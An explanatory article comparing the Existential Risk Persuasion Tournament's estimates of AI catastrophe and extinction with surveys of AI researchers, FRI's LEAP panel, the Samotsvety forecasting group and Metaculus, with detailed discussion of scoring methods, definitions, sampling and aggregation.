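# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI risk estimates compared with other surveys and forecasts

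## What the tournament asked and what its participants answered

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting exercise in which 169 people estimated the chances of large threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it online from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the participants were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on particular risks. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

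Most other published estimates of the danger from AI are higher than the superforecasters' 0.38%, often by a factor of ten or more. They come from surveys of AI researchers, from forecasting groups and websites, and from the heads of AI companies. The superforecasters may be outliers, but some of the gap could also come from differences in what counts as a disaster, the date by which it would happen, and who gave the estimate.

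Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, described the tournament's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, with a table of personal estimates that many people later cited. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock could not find a systematic survey that asked a large group the same questions about several risks. They spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered everything from AI having some bad effect to AI killing everyone.

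### Who took part

There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, reverses these numbers, but its tables list 88 superforecasters.) The superforecasters had earned the label in Tetlock's earlier research, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. Those questions mostly resolved within a year or two, so that record doesn't directly test how well they forecast outcomes for 2100 or very improbable events.

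To find experts, FRI wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which applicants counted as experts, and in which fields. FRI took more specialists in AI than in climate change because more of the questions were about AI. Around 30 of the 80 experts counted as AI experts, and the "AI expert" figures below come only from them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the task, and that it doesn't represent AI researchers in general. The organisers had advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

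### Stages and prizes

Participants first gave forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, mixing experts of all kinds, and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage it merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update again. Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, and each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all.

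The prizes were meant to reward both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and FRI paid the winners in cash. It also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Squared error is the standard example. Someone who thinks an event has probability *p* but reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* = *p*.

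This doesn't work for 2100. As Karger pointed out, it is hard to make people care about ten dollars that depend on an outcome so far away. Extinction adds a further snag, since if the pessimists turn out to be right there is nobody left to collect. FRI's substitute was reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. On each long-run question it went like this:

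1. The participant gave their own probability, with no accuracy payment attached.
2. The participant predicted what the superforecasters would answer and, separately, what the experts would answer.
3. FRI compared those predictions with the two groups' actual answers, which the participant could not see. The closer the predictions, the higher the score.

If you expect the other group to think hard and end up near the truth, your best guess at their answer is your own best guess at the truth. This fails if the group is bad at forecasting. Karger said that if you were asked to predict what random New Yorkers think about a complicated question, your best answer might be 50%. He also described an experiment on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500, with questions that resolved soon afterwards. The first group had no incentive, FRI paid the second for accuracy under a proper scoring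 rule, and the third had to predict superforecasters' answers. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. This is decent evidence that the method works for short-run questions, but nobody can yet check whether it works for questions about 2100.

The headline figures, 0.38% and 3%, are medians of participants' own forecasts from step 1. Hadshar lists incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary expert surveys, and the prizes for good arguments may well have made people more careful. However, the reciprocal-scoring reward applied to participants' guesses of other people's forecasts, not to the forecasts behind these medians.

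### What counted as a catastrophe

The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the population below 5,000. Many other estimates are for existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left billions of people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe, but the XPT would count it as neither catastrophe nor extinction. An AI-caused war that killed a billion people would count as an AI catastrophe in the XPT, but it wouldn't be an existential one if civilisation recovered. A person's estimate of existential catastrophe therefore may not fall between their two XPT answers. In the comments under Hadshar's post, a member of the project guessed that the organisers chose extinction and catastrophe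 because those are easier to define precisely.

The threshold of 5,000 survivors was central to the teams' arguments. Forecasters with low estimates emphasized how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Even an AI that had reason to fight armies would have little reason to hunt these people down. Forecasters with higher estimates answered that an AI could develop weapons nobody has thought of yet, or kill people as a side effect, such as by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Forecasters also disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time to matter, and whether anyone would be foolish enough to give it control of critical systems.

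### The figures

Hadshar gives these medians. The ratios are the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Ratio | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| **AI extinction** | | | |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
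| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and about 8 times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 to 2.6. Karger thinks the right measure depends on what the forecast is for. In a cost-benefit calculation, you multiply the probability by the damage, so the ratio between two forecasts is also the ratio between their expected damages. If the aim is to get the risk below a fixed level, say 5%, the absolute numbers matter more.

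The two groups also differ on timing. Subtracting one median from another is only a rough guide, but the superforecasters seem to put more than nine-tenths of their extinction risk after 2050, compared with a bit under two-thirds for the experts. Superforecasters also gave higher figures when FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can replace human labour across the board) arrives by 2070. The two groups come closest on how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction. By 2100, the superforecasters' extinction figure is 18% of their catastrophe figure, compared with 25% for the AI experts. The groups therefore disagree mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

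Karger said the experts and superforecasters gave virtually identical estimates of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction through AI, 0.38%, was about five times their estimate for extinction through nuclear war (0.074%), although they thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI one, at 4% against 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives medians of 6% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters for extinction from any cause. People sometimes mistake these for the AI figures.

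### The spread behind the medians

Because the answers are so uneven, the choice of average matters a great deal. If one of the 88 superforecasters answered 50%, that answer alone would add almost 0.6 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the entire median of 0.38%. A geometric mean is less sensitive to extremely high answers, but some participants entered exactly zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. The median avoids both problems, but it doesn't show how high the estimates above it are, which matters for calculating expected deaths.

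Neither group's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 represents a consensus. The highest superforecaster estimate is about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less, and the estimates within that half differ by a far larger factor than the two group medians do. The AI experts' estimates are closer together, and apart from two very low outliers, they range from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

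One way to choose among such answers is to look at the people who did best at reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports the medians for the top fifth of each group:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI catastrophe** | | | |
| Top superforecasters (16 people) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| Top AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| **AI extinction** | | | |
| Top superforecasters (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
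| Top AI experts (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

These are 0.088% and 0.24% for extinction by 2100, so the best-scoring experts gave lower estimates than the typical superforecaster. If forecasters who do better at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate about the distant future, the low estimates deserve more weight.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The median of five people is one person's answer. Superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants gave low figures, so a person with a low figure could score well just by projecting it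 onto everyone else. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants with strong worries about AI overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts, as they would if they were projecting. Accuracy on the questions that have already resolved doesn't settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no link between that accuracy and long-run estimates of risk.

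### How much the debate changed

Karger and colleagues concluded that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions whose answers could not embarrass them for decades.

AI extinction by 2100 is a partial exception. In the first, private stage, the superforecasters' median was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%, which had halved by the end. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris he was wary of attributing this to persuasion, because news during those months could have had the same effect. Drop-out also makes the change harder to interpret. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, against 19% of the superforecasters. Karger called this a big problem for measuring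 changes of mind. He was less worried about the final figures, because he thought most of those who left would not have changed their forecasts much anyway. He may be right, but this is a guess, since they had stopped answering.

### Criticisms from participants and readers

The complaint about the sample concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the 80 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, though the share among the 30 AI experts may differ. If such people are both more worried and more willing to join a tournament about existential risk, the experts' median is too high to represent expert opinion in general. Karger accepted the criticism and said that next time he would rather sample from a well-defined population.

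He also thought selection could have worked in the opposite direction, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned down the invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and that they wouldn't enjoy the exercise. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' median is too high as well.

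Several participants were unimpressed by the discussion. In comments quoted under Hadshar's post, one described it as barely above the level of a "normal Internet person" and said only about a third of the team joined in. The same person believed FRI had counted them as a superforecaster by mistake. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions (59 by McCluskey's count) instead of focusing on a few central disagreements about AI.

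Karger, who had followed the conversations as they happened, did not dispute that they were uneven. He found some excellent and others like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. But he replied that one can say of any study that people should have tried harder, and that this one had drawn more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier work on the same topics. He agreed that the tournament should have had fewer questions and a more structured debate. A handful of careless answers would hardly move a median of 88 people. McCluskey's account suggests a more serious problem, which is that many superforecasters may never have looked closely at the arguments about AI. Many of them suspected that recent progress was the same sort of hype that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

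Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen, may also have affected the answers. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier forecasts. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. A reader commenting on Hadshar's post suspected that these had pulled the AI experts towards 5%. A participant who had put AI extinction at 22% suspected instead that people took Ord's 10%, and a similar estimate from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as the extreme position and didn't want to go above it.

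Wording can matter, since asking differently shifted the answers by orders of magnitude in a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected tournament participants to be less susceptible because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities, but FRI had not tested this. The list of earlier forecasts can't by itself explain the gap between the groups, though, because the superforecasters had the same list and still answered 0.38%.

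### Where they would put the money

FRI also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide resources among the risks. The question had three versions: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share in every case but one. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second.

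This is compatible with their low probabilities. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people comes to about 30 million expected deaths, and AI was the largest single source of extinction risk in the superforecasters' estimates. The first two versions ask where a little more money or effort would do the most good, so the answer depends on how much each problem already receives. Hadshar tentatively suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time, but that nuclear risk should still get more in total.

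## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

The XPT's AI experts were volunteers rather than a sample of their field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has come closer to surveying the field. Its staff list the people who published at leading AI conferences in the previous year, find as many of their email addresses as they can, and invite either everyone they can reach or a random half. Its most quoted result is a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, about 13 times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%.

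The 2022 round ran from June to August, so it overlapped with the XPT. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It added four more publication venues for the October 2023 round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that 18,459 of their emails reached a working address and 2,778 people (15%) replied. They paid each respondent $50 and estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes.

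### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Nearly every respondent answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. They were to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

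AI Impacts also asked respondents one of several questions about extinction. In the general version, they estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 the group introduced another version, which added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording.

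The table shows medians, with means and the number of answers in brackets. The means for the three extinction questions come from the paper's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% (mean 14%, 559 people) | 5% (mean 9%, 2,704) |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 5% (mean 15.7%, 149) | 5% (mean 16.2%, 1,321) |
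| Loss-of-control version | 10% (mean 20.5%, 162) | 10% (mean 19.4%, 661) |
| Within 100 years | not asked | 5% (mean 14.4%, 655) |

None of these questions is the same as the XPT's. Assuming that HLMI exists removes one reason for giving a low answer. Someone who sees a 50% chance that HLMI ever arrives, and a 10% chance that it then turns out extremely badly, would answer 10% to a question that assumes HLMI but 5% to one that doesn't (ignoring disasters from weaker AI). In the XPT, a forecaster could also reach a low figure by expecting slow progress before 2100. However, the extinction questions don't include the assumption, and their medians are no lower, so the assumption probably doesn't raise answers much. But respondents who had been told to assume HLMI earlier in the survey may still have been assuming it when they answered those questions.

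Having to spread 100% over five outcomes could also lead people to put a few percent on each, though a quarter of the 2022 respondents put 0% on the extremely bad outcome.

The words about disempowerment probably matter more, because they include AI takeovers that people survive, which the XPT left out. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents to split their estimates, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts in its *FAQ* on methods that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. If the typical respondent meant a tenth of their 5% for literal extinction, that would be 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' figure, but if they meant most of it, their estimate would still be about ten times the superforecasters'.

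The deadline seems to matter much less. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by about two percentage points. The share of people who answered 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%. The XPT's deadline of 2100 is 23 years earlier than a century from 2023, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a factor of 13.

The median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version of the question and 5% for the general version. These answers are inconsistent if taken literally, because any extinction caused by humans failing to control AI is also an extinction caused by AI. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, since different people answered the two versions, or could reflect the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a more specific story more believable. The medians were the same in 2023 with far larger samples, so noise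 now looks like the weaker explanation. The five-percentage-point difference between the two versions is more than ten times the superforecasters' entire estimate.

Despite these problems, the surveys suggest that the XPT's AI experts were not unusually worried by the standards of their field. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals for the XPT's median estimates of extinction by 2100. The AI experts' interval, 0.49% to 10%, includes 5%, while the superforecasters' runs from 0.10% to 0.75%. The lowest comparable figure Grace and colleagues cite from AI researchers is a median of 2%, from a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others with slightly different questions. This is about five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but it is for an extremely bad outcome, which is broader than extinction.

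The combined forecast for the date by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, but the median risk estimates did not change. These results can be consistent because most of the risk questions have no deadline, and expecting HLMI sooner doesn't by itself make an eventual catastrophe more likely.

### Who replied, and how hard they thought

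About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't reply. If people who worry about AI were much more likely to take part, the 5% estimate would be a poor measure of the field's views. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objected to the framing of the extinction question and to the survey's links with effective altruism.

AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the share of committed AI safety researchers was at most roughly that. The best evidence is that the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%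 among people who had thought about those effects "a little" or "very little".

The team also compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they tended to give higher risk figures, so their underrepresentation would lower the estimate. These comparisons can't rule out a difference of opinion between respondents and otherwise similar non-respondents. Still, respondents who didn't care about the issue gave the same median as everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a worried minority produced the 5% figure.

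Another complaint about these surveys is that respondents did not deliberate. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject, and who considers it only for part of a 16-minute survey, is not giving a considered forecast. For many of these people, 5% may just mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts points out that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. But those people chose to think about it, perhaps because they were already worried. The XPT is better evidence in this respect because its participants had months to argue.

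A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that existential threats are not researchers' main concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about other things. In the 2023 survey, 86% of those asked thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

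### Later surveys

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report written early in 2026, still used the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey on AI timelines.

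Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ, so the results are only loosely comparable, and a preference for slowing down can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

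Some recent estimates look alarming mainly because they use a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds. They thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The XPT's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people.

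### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI now runs a survey that comes much closer to repeating the XPT's catastrophe question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a panel whose members answer new questions about AI every month. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. This is a broader group than the XPT's AI experts or the conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts.

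The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, reused the XPT's 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians under two scenarios for progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the medians for an AI catastrophe, with the XPT's for comparison:

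| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

FRI's summary gives these figures only for experts. It doesn't give a superforecaster median or an overall probability across all speeds of progress. You can't work out the overall probability from the two conditional forecasts without knowing how likely each scenario is. For example, someone might put the risk at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If those were the only two possible futures and they gave rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall figure would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If they gave it a 90% chance, the figure would be 9.2%. Progress could also fall between slow and rapid, and those futures need their own probabilities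 and risk estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally mistakenly reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. FRI had asked people to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, not how likely each scenario was. Even an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would have answered 25% for rapid if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Readers pointed this out and FRI corrected the post.

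Even with good probabilities for the scenarios, averaging the medians wouldn't give the median expert's overall forecast. The median forecast may come from a different expert in each scenario, and the experts who expect rapid progress may also be the ones who consider it most dangerous.

The two medians still limit what the overall median could be, if every expert thinks that faster progress means at least as much risk. Each person's overall estimate would then lie between their slow and rapid answers, so the median overall estimate would lie between 2% and 10%. The XPT's AI experts, at 12%, are above that range. They gave their figure in 2022, before several years of faster-than-expected progress that would, if anything, have raised estimates. This suggests their estimates were somewhat high compared with those of a broad panel of experts. But there were only 30 of them, and LEAP includes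 many economists and policy researchers, so part of the difference may come from whom FRI counts as an expert.

The superforecasters' 2.13% is just inside the bottom of the range. The LEAP experts' overall median could be that low only if most of them thought slow progress was nearly certain, so it is probably higher, but by less than a factor of five. The XPT superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe therefore looks low, but not drastically so. The same conclusion doesn't apply to extinction, where the gap between them and the AI experts was wider.

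In the ninth wave, FRI also asked for the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster answered 70%, higher than the median expert (62%) and the median member of the public (35%). The superforecasters' low estimates for human extinction therefore don't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

### AGI dates

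Superforecasters no longer expect AGI much later than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while domain experts gave 9%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median years for AGI of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, as of LEAP's eighth wave in April and May 2026.

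AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Unlike HLMI, it doesn't have to do physical work or be cheaper than human workers.

Both years are conditional on most LEAP panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group gave a median probability of 80%. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8) on the conditional forecast. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a typical expert's overall chance would reach 50% between those years. The same correction would also make the superforecasters' date later.

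The two groups have also moved closer on how much AI will matter. FRI twice asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. If the superforecasters gave low risk estimates in 2022 mostly because they expected AGI late, their risk estimates should have risen towards the experts' since then.

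## Forecasting groups, Metaculus and the heads of AI companies

### Samotsvety's forecasts

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, would take over by 2100. This complicates using the XPT as evidence that good forecasters aren't worried about AI, because Samotsvety's members have excellent records and some are superforecasters.

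Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition later renamed INFER, and won in 2020 and 2021. The competition compared each team's squared error with that of other forecasters, so a more negative score is better. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the team scored −3.259 in 2021, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the competition's "Pro Forecasters". The founders then invited others with strong records, mostly from the website Good Judgment Open. The listed members' squared errors on that site are 18% to 37% smaller than the median forecaster's. At least four of the eleven who forecast AI risk were superforecasters by May 2023.

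Lifland collected the answers and published them for Samotsvety. He also calculated separate figures for the five people who were not highly engaged effective altruists before they joined.

| | All 11 | The 5 others | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
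| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The takeover question assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI systems could plan and act strategically. The existential catastrophe question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, including one caused by people using it. That question assumed AGI by 2070, so the 38% is not an estimate of the overall risk.

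To combine the answers to a question, Lifland dropped the highest and the lowest, then took the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose five people answer 3%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%:

1. Dropping the extremes leaves 10%, 20% and 50%.
2. As odds, these are 0.111, 0.25 and 1.
3. Their product is 0.0278, and its cube root (because there are three answers) is 0.303.
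4. Converting back gives 0.303/1.303, or 23%.

The median of the same five answers is 20%. If the person who said 50% had said 80% instead, the median would still be 20%, but Lifland's method would give 32%. His method is therefore more sensitive to the size of the highest answers than the XPT's medians are. But this difference in method can't explain the gap between the two groups, because the lowest of the eleven answers on takeover was 3%, so any average of them, including the median, is at least 3%. That is about eight times the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, and above their 2.13% for catastrophe. The difference in definitions may explain more, because an AI takeover could leave most people alive.

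Effective altruism explains some, but not most, of Samotsvety's worry. The five members from outside the movement or on its edge gave lower risk estimates than the whole group, even though they thought AGI by 2100 was slightly more likely. Their 14% estimate is still far above any from the XPT's superforecasters. However, if Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers here too, the 14% is based on only three people's answers. Several of the five had also become more involved in effective altruism since joining Samotsvety, so they weren't fully independent of the others.

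### Samotsvety or the XPT's superforecasters?

The best argument for Samotsvety is that its members had looked at the case for AI risk in some detail. Most had at least read Joe Carlsmith's long report on whether AI systems will seek power, though some had only skimmed it or watched a talk, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI, though it was often modest. Lifland's consisted of research in his last undergraduate year and a job applying AI to open-ended reasoning. But according to McCluskey, many of the XPT's superforecasters never looked closely at these arguments. Lifland had expected "tons of skepticism" about Carlsmith's report from his Samotsvety colleagues and was surprised that almost all of them put the probability of disempowerment by 2070 at 5% or more.

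Lifland trusts the group's forecasts more than those of superforecasters in general, though he admits that he is biased. He trusts both less than the estimates of people with good judgment who have spent a very long time on the question, such as Carlsmith.

However, the XPT's median comes from 88 people, compared with Samotsvety's eleven, and those 88 had to face teams who disagreed with them. Samotsvety discussed a report that argues for taking the risk seriously. It published its forecasts without reasons, though Lifland had explained similar forecasts of his own in a book review. Some members had joined through social connections, which Lifland says made the group lean more towards effective altruism. Samotsvety's record, like the superforecasters', comes from short-run questions.

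Half of the XPT's superforecasters gave more than 0.38% for extinction, and some gave much more, so it would be easy to find four who are worried about AI. The overlap in membership is therefore not very surprising, but it does show that forecasting skill by itself doesn't lead people to low estimates. Studying the arguments probably raised the Samotsvety members' estimates, and people who already found the arguments plausible were probably also more likely to end up in the group. The published figures can't separate these two effects. A better test would give the same reading to a random sample of superforecasters.

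Even within Samotsvety, members' estimates did not converge after discussion. One member thought a takeover very unlikely and another thought it nearly certain. Lifland estimated 35%, but thought further reflection could move him anywhere between 10% and 90%. The estimates vary so widely that the difference between 25% and, say, 15% means very little.

### How Metaculus gets its figures

Metaculus is a website where anyone can open an account and make forecasts. Its usual AI risk figures come from a chain of three questions by a user called Tamay, part of a series named after Ragnarök, the end of the world in Norse myth:

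- By 2100, will the human population fall by at least 10% in any period of five years?
- If a global catastrophe like this occurs, will an AI failure be the cause?
- If an AI catastrophe occurs, will it reduce the population by 95% or more?

Multiplying the answers on population loss and cause gives the probability of an AI catastrophe, roughly as the XPT defined it. Multiplying that by the answer on severity gives the probability of near-extinction. The threshold for near-extinction here is much less strict than the XPT's, which required fewer than 5,000 survivors. A 95% loss from a population of eight billion would leave 400 million.

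Hadshar compared the XPT's estimates with two Metaculus forecasts for 2100: a 3.99% chance of losing more than 10% of humanity to AI, and a 1.9% chance of losing more than 95%. The first was less than twice the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe. The second was five times their estimate for the more severe outcome, but Metaculus's threshold for that outcome was easier to reach than the XPT's.

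More recent forecasts are higher and much less stable. All three figures for around October 2024 come from a copy of Tamay's severity question in *Ragnarök Question Series*. The 2025 figures for population loss and severity date from around August and come from Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. The 2025 figure for cause dates from around March and comes from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018). Even the newest figures are therefore over a year old. The figures in the bottom two rows are products of those in the other rows.

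| | October 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 30% | 35% |
| AI is the cause | 37% | 30% |
| At least 95% die, if AI is the cause | 68% | 22% |
| **AI catastrophe** | 11% | 10.5% |
| **AI near-extinction** | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The catastrophe forecast hardly changed, but the near-extinction forecast fell by more than two-thirds in less than a year. All of that fall comes from the severity question, which stood at 45% partway through, around December 2024, with 241 forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019). The fall is probably because few people answer this question and their answers vary widely, so a handful of new or revised forecasts can move the result a long way. It is hard to think of anything that happened in those months to make AI catastrophes so much more survivable.

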